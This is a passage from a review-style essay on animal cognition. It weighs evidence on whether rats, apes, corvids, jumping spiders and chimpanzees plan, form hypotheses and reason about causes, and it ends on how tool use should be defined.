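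In the "Jumper" task, the rat's virtual position shifted to whatever location its cells represented. In the "Jedi" task, the rat stayed where it was and had to move an object to the goal and hold it there. Three rats succeeded at both tasks and a fourth failed at both. Jumper trials took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds when the rats ran, partly because the decoding added a few seconds. When Lai and colleagues kept the same trajectories but shuffled the goals, reaching them would have taken much longer, so the rats were not succeeding by mentally wandering until they hit the goal.

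In 2025, *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* reported that rats could learn to activate representations of remote places chosen by the experimenters, without a specific cue to prompt the memory. They switched to a new place when the target changed. The activity typically jumped straight to the target instead of running along a path towards it.

These rats could control one part of simulation, representing places where they were not, which an animal must do to plan a journey. But the researchers rewarded them for producing the activity, and representing a place is different from working out how to get there or comparing it with an alternative. Lai and colleagues also found that the rats' success did not depend on the brief bursts in which replay occurs, and nobody knows whether rats control replay.

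### Apes and ravens that save tools

Experiments on apes and birds have tested planning over longer periods. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call worked with bonobos and orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get a treat from an apparatus. They blocked the apparatus and let an ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape then spent an hour in a waiting room while the researchers removed any tools it had left behind. To get the treat, it had to take a suitable tool with it and bring it back.

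*Mental Leap*, a report in Science News, describes tests of three bonobos and three orangutans, with 16 trials each. They succeeded 7 times on average, but one succeeded 15 times and another only twice. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then took a harder test, with a night between choosing the tool and using it, and brought the right one about half the time. In another experiment, the apes could not see the apparatus when they chose.

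Mulcahy and Call also tested whether apes would carry a tool just because doing so brought a reward. In a fourth experiment, new apes received a treat for bringing back the right tool but did not get to use it. They brought it back on only 2 of 16 trials. This counts against a simple habit of carrying, but it was also harder for these apes to learn the connection between the tool and the treat, because they never used the tool to get one.

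In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave five hand-raised ravens a similar test. Four learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and four learned to trade a token for food. Before the first test, the birds saw the baited box without a stone, or met the trader without a token. An hour later, in a different place, they chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. They then had to wait another 15 minutes before they could use the object.

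The ravens picked the token 143 times out of 144 and later traded about 78 per cent of the tokens they had picked. On average, they chose and used the stone on about 11 of 14 trials. They also did well when the delay was 17 hours. When the tray included a less attractive piece of food that they could eat at once, they still picked the stone or token on about 73 per cent of trials, and on every trial when there was no delay.

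Three of the birds took both tests, so there were eight first trials. The birds picked the useful object on all eight and used it on six. If they had picked at random from four objects, the chance of eight correct picks would have been 1 in 65,536, so they were clearly not guessing. Because these were first trials, they had not learned the answer during the test. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that habit cannot explain the result either, but the birds had already earned food with the useful objects, including 35 times with the token, and had never earned any with the others.

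### Lind's model

Johan Lind, a zoologist at Stockholm University, set out to discover how much these earlier rewards could explain. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), he simulated both studies with a model that combines classical and instrumental conditioning. The model stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of responding to a stimulus in a certain way, such as picking up a token. The other, w, is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired. After each step, the model updates both:

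v ← v + α(u′ + w′ − v)

w ← w + α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w′ is its acquired value, and α is the learning rate. The token has no inborn value. But a raven that repeatedly trades it gets food from a person, so the sight of the person acquires value. Picking up the token leads to the person, so picking it up acquires value too. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and it is also why a rabbit will work to hear a clicker that has often come before food.

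Lind gave food a value of 6, set α to 0.2 and started every action with a value of 1. If we leave out the small costs that he attached to actions, the value of picking up the token changes like this:

| Trades so far | With acquired values | Without acquired values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 0.11 |
| 35 | 5.98 | 0.00 |

The value falls at first because the person has not yet acquired value when the bird first picks up the token. In the right-hand column it keeps falling because picking up the token never brings food immediately.

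The model then chooses between actions with probabilities in proportion to e^(βv), where β determines how strongly it favours higher values. Lind set β to 1 and assumed that the ravens had five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, which would lower the value of picking one up to 0.33. A simulated raven facing the tray for the first time would therefore pick the token about 99 per cent of the time:

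e^5.98 / (e^5.98 + 3e^0.33) ≈ 0.99

If the tray also held a piece of food worth 2, it would still pick the token about 97 per cent of the time. It would appear to show self-control, but it would just be choosing the object with the higher value.

### What the simulations do and do not explain

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests, with the same learning rate for apes and ravens. Like the real animals, the simulated ones chose the useful object more often than chance. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes. Lind attributed the difference to training, because the ravens had more practice and, unlike the apes, could learn beforehand that the other objects were useless.

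Lind also offered an explanation for the ravens' perfect scores when there was no delay. Kabadayi and Osvath thought the birds were considering when the reward would come, since an object valuable only in itself should be equally attractive with or without a delay. In Lind's model, the object's value depends on how often choosing it leads to food. With a delay, the birds got food only every second time they chose the object, but without one they could get food every time.

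This explanation needs some trials to work, yet the ravens chose correctly on all seven first trials without a delay. If they still had a 73 per cent chance of choosing correctly, they would have got all seven right about one time in nine, so luck is also a reasonable explanation.

Lind's model did not match the results exactly. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones, and they chose the immediate food over the token more often. The apes that did not get to use the tool brought it back less often than the model predicted. Lind also assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms. The model therefore does not explain how a raven came to keep a stone for 15 minutes, or why the birds started hiding the objects for later during these tests. Ravens habitually hide food, so they may have extended an existing behaviour.

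Lind left out experiments on food-storing jays, and his model does not include changing states such as hunger. Scrub jays store food in a place where that kind will be missing at breakfast, and they can prepare for a future hunger that differs from their present one. Critics think this ability may be specific to storing food, in which case the birds might not be able to plan anything else.

The model cannot simulate an outcome. It looks up values learned from earlier rewards, so it is Popperian only in the loose sense. Lind noted that it still meets Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of flexible planning, which requires an animal to make decisions about "futures outside one's current sensory scope" in matters for which it has no inborn predisposition. If a model without foresight can meet this definition, passing a test based on it does not establish that an animal plans in the strict sense.

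But Lind showed only that associative learning could have produced the main results, not that it did. A real raven may have both valued the token and foreseen the trade. To distinguish learned value from foresight, he recommended testing animals without rewards, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats. For example, a raven could watch from behind glass as the trader began to refuse tokens and accept stones. If the raven had never traded a stone but picked one at its next opportunity, the values it had learned from its own trades would not explain the choice.

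### Lind's paradox

Lind's broader complaint was that researchers treat associative learning inconsistently. Computer scientists credit it for programs that play video games at a human level and beat masters at Go, chess and shogi, but many researchers who study animals either do not mention it or consider it too crude to explain flexible behaviour. He called this the associative learning paradox.

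He is right that researchers often test planning against too weak an alternative explanation. They may show that an animal is doing more than repeating immediately rewarded actions and conclude that it must be planning. But most animals can learn through both classical and instrumental conditioning, and the table above shows how much difference combining them makes. An experiment that rules out the explanation in the right-hand column does not rule out the one in the left-hand column.

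His examples from computing are less helpful to his case. The programs that mastered Go and chess learned from reward, but they also planned by searching through possible future moves before choosing one. The video-game program is a better comparison, although it needed far more practice than the ravens had. Powerful learning in a machine makes it more plausible that learning could explain an animal's behaviour, but researchers still have to show that the animal had enough experience to learn it.

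### Crows that use one tool to get another

Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave crows a problem with several steps. In one version, a crow started with a short stick and had to use it to pull a stone out of a tube, then drop the stone into a box to release meat. Another tube contained a longer stick, which was useless for opening the box. A wooden screen hid each stage from the others, so the crow had to remember what was where. A second version reversed the roles of stick and stone.

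Of the 14 crows in the first experiment, 11 began with the stick version. Four of them quickly reached the standard of 16 correct choices out of 20, and four more eventually did. One crow, Saturn, got all 20 right, which would happen by guessing about once in a million attempts. The version that began with a stone was much harder. Only four of the same 11 crows passed it, and none of the three that tried it first passed within 40 trials.

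The second experiment mixed these two versions with a new one, in which the crow could take its stone straight to the box of meat. The crow had to adjust its choice to the final goal instead of always fetching another tool. Four of eight crows passed, two of them within 26 trials. Saturn failed. A general liking for one object explains this experiment less well than the raven studies, because the crow sometimes had to fetch a stone, sometimes a stick and sometimes neither.

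In the third experiment, both places held the same tool, but the crow could extract it from only one of them. All three crows that took this test passed the stick version within 20 trials, with scores of 18, 17 and 16. Gruber and colleagues took this as evidence that the crows could plan with a kind of information they had not needed before. However, the correct choice was a stone in a tube, which had already led to meat in the earlier experiments, so the crows might have repeated what had worked. That explanation is also doubtful, because no crow passed the stone version within 20 trials, even though it too repeated an earlier correct choice.

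Gruber and colleagues called their results conclusive evidence that some crows plan several moves ahead, and described the birds as Popperian. I would not go that far, because the crows had extensive training and still got food for correct choices during the tests. In training, they learned to choose a tool for an apparatus they could not see, making about 31 errors on average before they could do this with tools in separate compartments. A learner like Lind's might manage the task if it could attach different values to a tool depending on which apparatus it had just seen. None of these studies tested such a learner on the crows' exact training, so the strict interpretation is still the more natural one for the best birds, though others remain possible.

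### A spider that takes detours

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by taking a detour to a good place to attack. Their brains would fit on a pinhead. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which a spider on a tower could see two boxes, one containing lures made from dead prey and the other containing pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and first walk away from them to find the start of the right walkway.

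Once the spider left the tower, the researchers removed the contents of both boxes, so it could no longer navigate by looking at its prey. Of the spiders that chose a walkway, 251 took the correct one and 15 took the wrong one. Each spider had only one trial and had never seen the apparatus before, so past rewards on the task are a far less likely explanation than in the bird and ape studies.

It does not rule out an inborn routine. *Portia*'s ancestors presumably ate more if they were good at detours, and selection may have given the spider a rule such as tracing a path back from the prey with its eyes and heading for where the path begins. Such a rule could handle many different layouts. It might even count as a simple form of planning, though the spider would be searching the scene in front of it instead of an internal model, and would then only have to remember where to go.

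Cross and colleagues suggest that *Portia* is Popperian partly because it uses representations, internal states that stand in for things in the world. In another experiment, a shutter hid a spider's prey for 90 seconds. The spider was less likely to attack if a different kind of prey was there when the shutter rose. It evidently remembered what it had seen, but this doesn't show that it could predict the result of an action.

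*Portia* can also benefit from trial and error. Researchers put spiders on a small island and decided in advance whether leaping or swimming would get them off it. Spiders that succeeded usually used the same method for the next stretch of water, while those that failed usually switched. If this counts as learning from reward, it provides the evidence for spiders that was missing from the review Godfrey-Smith used.

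### How strong is the case for each animal?

All these animals are Popperian in the loose sense. The strict sense separates them more:

| Animal | Case for strict simulation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | Fairly strong for representing future routes, weaker for choosing by them | Replay maintains memories or reflects a decision already made |
| Bonobos and orangutans | Suggestive, with large differences between individuals | The right tool had acquired value in training |
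| Ravens | Suggestive, with good results on first trials | The stone and token had acquired value in training |
| New Caledonian crows | The strongest behavioural case here, but only for some birds | The crows learned which choice suited each arrangement |
| *Portia* | Suggestive, with the best control for past rewards | An inborn routine for finding detours |

Researchers can watch a rat's brain represent a route, but they have not shown that the rat chooses by comparing such routes. The crows made choices that are hard to explain without some kind of forethought, but nobody recorded their brain activity at the time.

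## Do animals form hypotheses?

Most tests of planning measure how well an animal chooses an action, so an animal can pass them without forming any hypothesis about the world. For example, a crow that fetches a stone to open a box of meat has chosen a good action and may have foreseen the result, but it need not have wondered how the box works.

A hypothesis, unlike a candidate action, is true or false whatever the animal does, and it can be relevant to many different actions. An animal that thinks there is food in a locked box has a reason to look for another way in. It can also test the hypothesis by shaking the box and listening for a rattle, even though shaking the box doesn't bring it any food.

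A creature can test candidate actions without forming hypotheses. A chess program searches through future moves without checking whether a bishop might move differently. Similarly, a rat could try out routes on its internal map of a maze without ever considering that the map might be wrong.

People apply Popper's phrase about letting our hypotheses die in our stead to both, which obscures this difference. Godfrey-Smith describes an animal working out what would happen if it performed an action, and writes that our "theories" die. Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, writes about hypotheses dying, then defines a Popperian animal as one that tests potential behaviours "offline".

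### Krechevsky's rats

Isadore Krechevsky, who worked with Tolman at Berkeley, made the classic claim for animal hypotheses in *"Hypotheses" in Rats* (1932). His rats repeatedly chose between two passages that differed in several ways, such as side and brightness, and only one of these differences indicated where the food was. The average score of a group stayed near chance for a long time, which looked like random trial and error. But when Krechevsky examined individual rats, he found that their choices were systematic. A rat might go right again and again, then alternate between left and right, and only later follow the light. He thought the rats were trying out one solution after another.

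Kenneth Spence, an American psychologist who defended reward learning, replied in 1936 that gradual learning would produce such runs by itself. In a simplified version of his idea, a rat has a separate strength for each feature of a passage. "Right" starts at 5 because the rat happens to prefer that side, and "left", "lit" and "dark" start at 0. The rat takes the passage whose features have the higher total. Finding food adds 1 to both features of the passage the rat took, and finding none subtracts 1 from both. The food is always in the lit passage, which alternates between right and left.

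| Trip | Lit side | Total for right | Total for left | Choice | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 5 | 0 | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Left | 6 | 1 | Right | No |
| 3 | Right | 6 | −1 | Right | Yes |
| 4 | Left | 5 | 2 | Right | No |
| 5 | Right | 7 | −2 | Right | Yes |
| 6 | Left | 4 | 3 | Right | No |
| 7 | Right | 8 | −3 | Right | Yes |
| 8 | Left | 3 | 4 | Left | Yes |

This rat goes right seven times in a row and then follows the light from the eighth trip on. It has only been adding and subtracting, although it seems to drop one idea and adopt another.

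The two explanations differ over what a rat learns about brightness while it keeps going right. If the rat is testing an idea about sides, it should learn little about brightness, so moving the food to the dark passage at that point should not slow its learning. On Spence's account, the rat's tendency to choose the lit passage has been growing all along, so the move should slow its learning. Experiments in the 1930s and 1940s gave mixed results, though several supported Spence.

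Even if Krechevsky was right, "hypothesis" is too strong a word. "Keep going right" is a rule for action, and a rat can follow it, and abandon it when it fails, without conjecturing where the food is.

### Making an effect happen again

Causal knowledge is a better place to look for hypotheses, because an animal that conjectures that one thing causes another can use the conjecture to do something new. *Of babies and birds* (Taylor, Cheke and colleagues, 2014) describes a test for such abilities, which Godfrey-Smith calls Pearlian. The test used a clear plastic box with six holes and a reward on a platform inside. If a small block fell through the correct hole onto the platform, the platform turned and released the reward.

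On some trials, the block sat on a ledge inside the box with a reward attached. When the subject pulled at this reward, it accidentally knocked the block onto the platform and got the other reward too. On the remaining trials, the block lay on the ground in front of the box. A subject that understood what the falling block did could pick it up and drop it through the correct hole. Reward learning alone would teach the subject to pull or push the block on the ledge, but not to lift it from the ground.

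None of the five New Caledonian crows in the main group solved the problem in 100 attempts each, although they all quickly learned to push the block off the ledge. By the end they were ignoring the block when it lay on the ground. Of 22 two-year-olds, who got marbles instead of meat, 16 solved it. One did so before seeing the block fall, so the researchers left that child out of further analysis. The other 15 took about six trials on average. Of the 14 the researchers examined in detail, nine put the block straight into the correct hole, a much higher proportion than the one in six expected from guessing. The other five had tried a wrong hole first and may have succeeded by trial and error.

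The crows were physically able to pick up the block and drop it into the box. Three other crows learned to do this after the researchers moved the block further from the box in stages and rewarded each stage. They took about 112 trials on average.

Jacobs and colleagues (2015), in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, replied that the conclusion was premature because of problems with both the method and the theory behind it. The comparison was uneven. The researchers tested only five crows, all recently caught from the wild, while the children sat on a carer's lap and an adult encouraged them to "get the ball". Taylor and colleagues pointed out that this encouragement did not tell the children what to do, but it may have suggested that they could do something to get the ball.

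Crows in an earlier experiment by von Bayern and colleagues came closer. After learning to push down a platform with their beaks, they dropped a stone on it when it was out of reach. Taylor and colleagues thought the results differed because those birds had felt the contact themselves, whereas their own had only watched one object hit another. *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* lists other ways a bird could discover stone dropping. The bird might understand that contact makes the platform collapse, or it might have learned that contact goes with food without knowing why. It might also poke an object into the tube to extend its reach, find the object too short and let go.

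The underlying question, according to Taylor (2020), is whether crows only notice regularities or also infer causes they cannot observe. Daniel Povinelli, an American biologist, thinks chimpanzees only notice regularities. The box experiment does not settle the question for crows, since an animal might infer hidden causes in some situations but not in this one.

### Do rats know what they have caused?

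In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues claimed that rats can tell the difference between observing an event and causing it. Their rats learned that a light came before a tone and also before food, so the light could be a common cause of both. If a rat hears the tone, the light has probably just come on, so food is likely. But if the rat produced the tone itself, the tone is no evidence that the light came on. In Pearl's notation, P(food | tone) is high, while P(food | do(tone)) is no higher than usual.

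The researchers then gave the rats a lever. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone, while others heard the tone regardless of what they did. The rats that had caused the tone checked the food tray less often than those that had only heard it. Other rats had learned that the tone came before the light and the light came before food. For them, producing the tone should still lead to food, and they searched about equally often whether they had caused the tone or only heard it.

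Dominic Dwyer and colleagues objected in 2009 that a rat cannot press a lever and search the food tray at the same time, so the rats that caused the tone searched less because they were busy pressing. The best evidence against this comes from the rats that learned the chain, which also had to press the lever but kept searching. However, Dwyer and colleagues ran their own experiments and argued that competition between the two responses could explain the behaviour without causal reasoning.

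Blaisdell's rats had an easier task than Taylor's crows. The rats only had to expect the right outcome after pressing a lever that produced the tone, whereas the crows had to invent a way to produce the effect. If the rats did reason about causes, they used a causal model to predict an outcome. That is more direct evidence of planning than of forming hypotheses, because the rats could have used the model without treating it as one possibility among several.

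### Two possibilities at once

An animal that holds a hypothesis open to evidence should allow for the possibility that the hypothesis is wrong. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested for this in 2016 with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. They dropped a reward into the top, and it could come out of either exit at the bottom. A subject that sees both outcomes are possible can catch the reward every time by putting a hand under each exit, while one that covers a single exit will miss it about half the time.

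They tested 90 children aged two to four and eight apes. Most of the four-year-olds covered both exits from the first trial. The apes and the youngest children usually covered only one, and those that covered both on one trial often went back to covering one. The psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have suggested that young children and animals may fail in this way because they imagine one outcome and treat it as a fact rather than a possibility.

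Apes might also fail the forked-tube task because it requires both hands to do the same thing at once, or because catching half the treats is good enough for them. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Jan Engelmann and colleagues had chimpanzees protect two pieces of food from a human competitor. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when the competitor might go for either than when they could tell which piece was at risk. This suggests that the forked-tube results understate chimpanzees' abilities, though an animal might also protect both pieces because it is generally less sure of itself.

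In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) looked for this uncertainty by letting chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees were more likely to swap if they had not seen which cup the food went into. They were also more likely to swap when there were more hiding places. A chimpanzee that treated its guess as a fact would have no reason to accept the smaller reward. However, the chimpanzees that swapped may have been responding to a feeling of doubt, which differs from thinking that the food may be in the other cup.

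### Ruling things out

If food is in one of two cups and one is empty, the food must be in the other. Jones and Call's chimpanzees changed their choices appropriately when they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen. In older experiments that Huber reviews, chimpanzees watched a person put different foods in two boxes and later eat one of the foods. The chimpanzees then went to the other box without trial and error. Huber considers this thinking rather than learning because the animal connects something it perceives with something it can only imagine, such as food inside a closed box.

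In a test with two cups, an animal can succeed just by avoiding the empty one. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published a better test in 2016, using two pairs of cups with a reward hidden in each pair. The experimenter shows that one cup is empty. The cup paired with it must then contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair has only a 50 per cent chance of containing one. A child who only avoids the empty cup would choose among the other three at random and pick the certain one a third of the time. Three-year-olds chose it much more often than that, but children of two and a half did not. A grey parrot called Griffin later passed a version of the task.

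Huber and his colleagues gave kea parrots and Goffin's cockatoos a touchscreen test that also goes beyond avoidance. The birds first learned that one picture was right and another wrong. They then chose between the wrong picture and a new one, A, and between the right picture and another new one, B. A bird that reasoned by exclusion would infer that A was right and B wrong, so it should then choose A over a new picture, C, and another new picture, D, over B. A bird that guessed would get all four choices right one time in 16, yet most birds of both species passed. A bird that just repeated its earlier choice of A and rejection of B would also pass, so the test does not prove that the birds drew a conclusion about either picture.

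Three of six dogs solved a similar task. Huber's review includes Rico, a border collie whose owner had taught him the names of more than 200 objects. When someone asked for a toy by a name he had never heard, he fetched the only unfamiliar object from the next room. He may have excluded the toys whose names he knew, though a dog drawn to new things could make the same choice. Huber concludes that at least some dogs can reason by exclusion, but acknowledges that findings are mixed and individuals differ. His evidence supports inference about hidden objects better than it supports the "mental trials" of possible actions that his title suggests.

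### Chimpanzees that change their minds

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested how chimpanzees respond when new evidence conflicts with old. In the first experiment, a chimpanzee might hear one box rattle, choose it, and then see food through a window in the other. It could choose again. In other trials, the stronger clue, the sight of food, came first.

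A rational chimpanzee would give each clue the same weight whichever came first. Suppose a rattle makes a box three times as likely as the other to hold the food, and seeing food in a box makes it 20 times as likely. If box A rattles, the odds are 3 to 1 for A. If the chimpanzee then sees food in box B, the odds become 20 to 3 for B, and it should switch. If it sees the food first, the odds are 20 to 1 for B, and a rattle from A lowers them to 20 to 3, so it should stay with B.

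*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, reports that chimpanzees followed this pattern in its first two experiments, each with 15 animals. They switched more often when the first clue was the weaker one, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. This result alone does not require reflection, because an animal that had learned a fixed strength for each kind of clue could follow the stronger one.

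The later experiments make that explanation harder to defend. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes a third experiment in which a strong clue pointed to one box, a weak clue pointed to another and the remaining box was empty. When the researchers removed the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue, so they had not forgotten the weak clue when they got the stronger one. In a fourth experiment, they were more likely to change their minds after a new kind of clue than after the experimenter shook the same box again. An animal that gave every rattle equal weight would have counted the second shake as new evidence.

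In the fifth experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, the researchers undermined a clue without offering a better one. A chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf. The stone could have made the noise, so the chimpanzee no longer had a reason to expect food, whereas the leaf could not have, so something else must still be inside. The chimpanzees switched more often after the stone. Both objects were inedible, so the chimpanzees could not simply have been avoiding boxes with inedible contents. The effect was about as large in a visual version, in which the "food" behind blurry glass turned out to be a picture of an apple.

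This is the strongest evidence here that an animal can hold a hypothesis. A chimpanzee that gives up a box because a stone explains the noise is treating the noise as evidence about what is inside. Schleihauf and colleagues go further and say that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "within a reflective process". Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that some reflection is involved. He takes no position on its content but suggests that the apes might think in pictures.

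The experimenter supplied all the clues in these tests, but O'Madagain and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, let apes look for their own. As *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* explains, an ape looked through windows in two boxes and chose the one with the larger reward. The researchers then turned the boxes to show other windows, with lenses that could make the larger reward look smaller. When the two views conflicted, apes and five-year-olds looked in from above before making their final choice, while three-year-olds did not. The apes first checked the box they had originally believed was better. Looking brought no food by itself, so it is a simple example of testing a belief, which Sultan apparently failed to do with his strings.

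Apes seem less interested in what others believe. When a partner pointed to the other box, children checked again but chimpanzees took no notice. In the conference abstract, however, chimpanzees that had chosen without evidence and could tell that a competitor had seen some were more likely to change their choice than in the reverse case. The statistical support was much weaker than in the other experiments, since a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 100. The chimpanzees may take a competitor into account only when they can tell that it has seen better evidence.

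These results do not show that animals in general weigh the reliability of evidence. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, researchers let two-year-old children, dogs and pigs learn that one person's signals always showed where a reward was, while another's were right only half the time. All three groups responded unselectively to unreliability, though to different degrees. Two-year-olds can form some hypotheses about causes, so failing this test does not show that a creature forms no hypotheses.

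### Kanzi's imaginary juice

To consider a hypothesis without believing it, an animal has to represent a situation while keeping it separate from what it takes to be real. Pretending requires the same ability. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested for this ability in a 43-year-old bonobo that understood some spoken English and communicated with a keyboard of symbols.

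An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two clear, empty cups, then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug. When asked "Where's the juice?", Kanzi pointed to the other cup on 34 of 50 trials. He got no reward for being right, and guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time. He did about as well with an imaginary grape, on 31 of 45 trials. To check whether he thought the juice was real, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice. He chose the real juice on 14 of 18 trials.

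The control does not rule out every simpler explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), the psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggests that Kanzi had learned to point to cups with something in them. When both cups looked empty, he may have picked the one nobody had tipped out, in case it held something he could not see. Povinelli, in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, similarly suggests that Kanzi may just have noticed which cup the researcher had not touched. A test in which an experimenter tips a cup for a reason unrelated to the game would help to distinguish these explanations from pretence.

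Kanzi also followed a game that humans had started. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, Harvard psychologist Paul Harris said that two-year-olds routinely invent pretence themselves, for example by drinking from empty cups. Even if Kanzi did imagine the juice, he did not need to ask whether it was there. The result is evidence for one ingredient of hypothetical thought in one ape with an exceptional upbringing.

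### Children as experimenters

Young children look for evidence themselves, as well as revising their beliefs when someone gives it to them. In *Where Science Starts* (2011), Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz showed preschoolers a toy that lit up when beads touched it. Some children saw that every bead worked, while others saw that only some did. The children then got a pair of beads joined together. Those who had seen every bead work had nothing to find out, and hardly any of them pulled the pair apart to try each bead. Those who knew that some beads did not work were much more likely to do so. When given a pair that would not come apart, some children turned it so that only one bead touched the toy.

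These children chose an action for the information it would give them. Putting both beads on the toy would often have made it light up, but it could not have shown which bead was responsible. The apes that peeked into boxes also gathered information, but they only had to look at the thing they wanted to know about. The children had to work out which observation would distinguish two possible causes.

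Preschoolers also want to know why things happen. In 2009, Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that preschoolers talking with adults were more likely to repeat a question or propose their own answer if the adult's reply had not explained anything. Schleihauf thinks this exchange of reasons is what makes human rationality special.

An ape without language cannot ask "why?", so the absence of such questions is weak evidence that apes aren't curious about causes. In *Do Chimpanzees Seek Explanations?* (2001), Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii looked for this curiosity in behavior instead. They gave chimpanzees and young children blocks to stand upright, including one that looked normal but had a hidden weight that made it fall over. Many of the children turned the block over or felt its base, as if looking for the reason, while the chimpanzees kept trying to stand it up. This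 difference is better evidence than the absence of questions, but the chimpanzees had learned to stand blocks up for food and may have seen no benefit in inspecting one.

A fairer comparison would make the explanation useful to the ape. Researchers could join two blocks, only one of which opens a box of food, and let a chimpanzee handle them before it has to choose one to keep. If it tried the blocks separately only when it did not know which one worked, it would be experimenting as the children did.

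## What does tool use show about intelligence?

Many of the animals that did well in planning tests, such as the crows and apes, were using tools. Dennett thought that a creature needs intelligence to use a tool, and that a well-designed tool makes it more intelligent. These two claims need different evidence, because an animal may use a tool without being clever, and a tool may help a user who does not understand it.

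### What counts as a tool

The most widely used definition comes from *Animal Tool Behavior* (2011), a catalogue of reported cases by Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Benjamin Beck. On their definition, an animal is using a tool if it meets three conditions:

1. It uses an object from its surroundings that is either unattached or, like a hook on a rope, attached but free to move.
2. It uses the object to change the form, position or condition of something else, of another animal or of itself, and does so more efficiently than it could without the object.
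3. It holds and directly manipulates the object during or before use, and is responsible for positioning it properly.

A chimpanzee that pokes a stick into a termite mound is clearly using a tool, but other cases are harder to classify. Brooks and Yamamoto (2021) point out in *Dog Stick Chewing* that Shumaker and his co-authors treated nests as borderline, even though a bird carries twigs and arranges them to protect its eggs. *Brain Gene Regulatory Networks Coordinate Nest Construction in Birds* suggests that nest building in zebra finches relies partly on circuits that other birds use for tools, and partly on separate ones.

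Bait is just as awkward for the standard definition of a tool. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021) mentions an assassin bug that holds up a dead termite to lure live ones. The termite counts as a tool. Another species of assassin bug uses its own leg as a lure in much the same way, but the leg doesn't count because it is part of the bug.

A hermit crab carries a snail's shell that protects its soft body, so it seems to meet all three conditions, but most people would call the shell a home rather than a tool. In 2009, Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman argued that octopuses they had watched in Indonesia were a better example of tool use. The octopuses carried halves of coconut shell and later hid inside them. Carrying the shells made walking awkward and gave the octopuses no protection.

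People disagree about what counts as tool use. According to *Robot tool use*, some would say that a chimpanzee uses a tool if it hits a nut with a rock but not if it hits the nut against a rock, while others would count both. Beck admitted in 1980 that after 15 years of trying to define tool use he had "not been totally successful" (quoted in *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*).

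Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam proposed a narrower category called tooling, in which an animal grasps an object and, while still holding it, uses it like an extension of the body to act on a target. Raking in a banana is tooling, but dropping a stone into a tube is not, because the animal lets go of the stone. Colbourne and colleagues applied this definition to the 2011 catalogue and found that only 81 of 201 types of tool use included any tooling. They also found that more than half of the reports of tooling rested on anecdotes.

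Anecdotes can be very weak evidence of tool use. *Evidence of tool use in a seabird* (Fayet, Hansen and Biro, 2019) reports sightings of two puffins scratching themselves with sticks, one in Wales and one in Iceland. The only video lasts 11 seconds and shows the stick touching the bird for less than one second. The puffin may instead have been shaking its head or trying to scratch itself with its beak.

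All these definitions describe what an animal does with an object, and Beck deliberately left mental processes out of his. So an animal can satisfy the definition without much thought. Brooks and Yamamoto argue that a puppy chewing a stick to soothe its gums is using a tool, but stress that this would not make it a sophisticated reasoner.

### Why tool use alone is weak evidence

Some digger wasps hold an object such as a stone and use it to pound the soil over their burrows. A whole species pounds in much the same way, in one situation and for one purpose, which suggests an inherited routine. The behaviour still impressed Lloyd Morgan, and Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, quote his remark that some would call it "rational". Weaver ants hold their larvae against the nest so that the larvae's silk binds it together, and a Darwinian creature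 could do this or pound soil as the wasps do.

Researchers call such tool use stereotyped and contrast it with flexible tool use, in which an animal varies its tools and techniques to suit the task. Colbourne and Auersperg say that some insects, despite their small brains, use objects with surprising flexibility, though few researchers have studied them.

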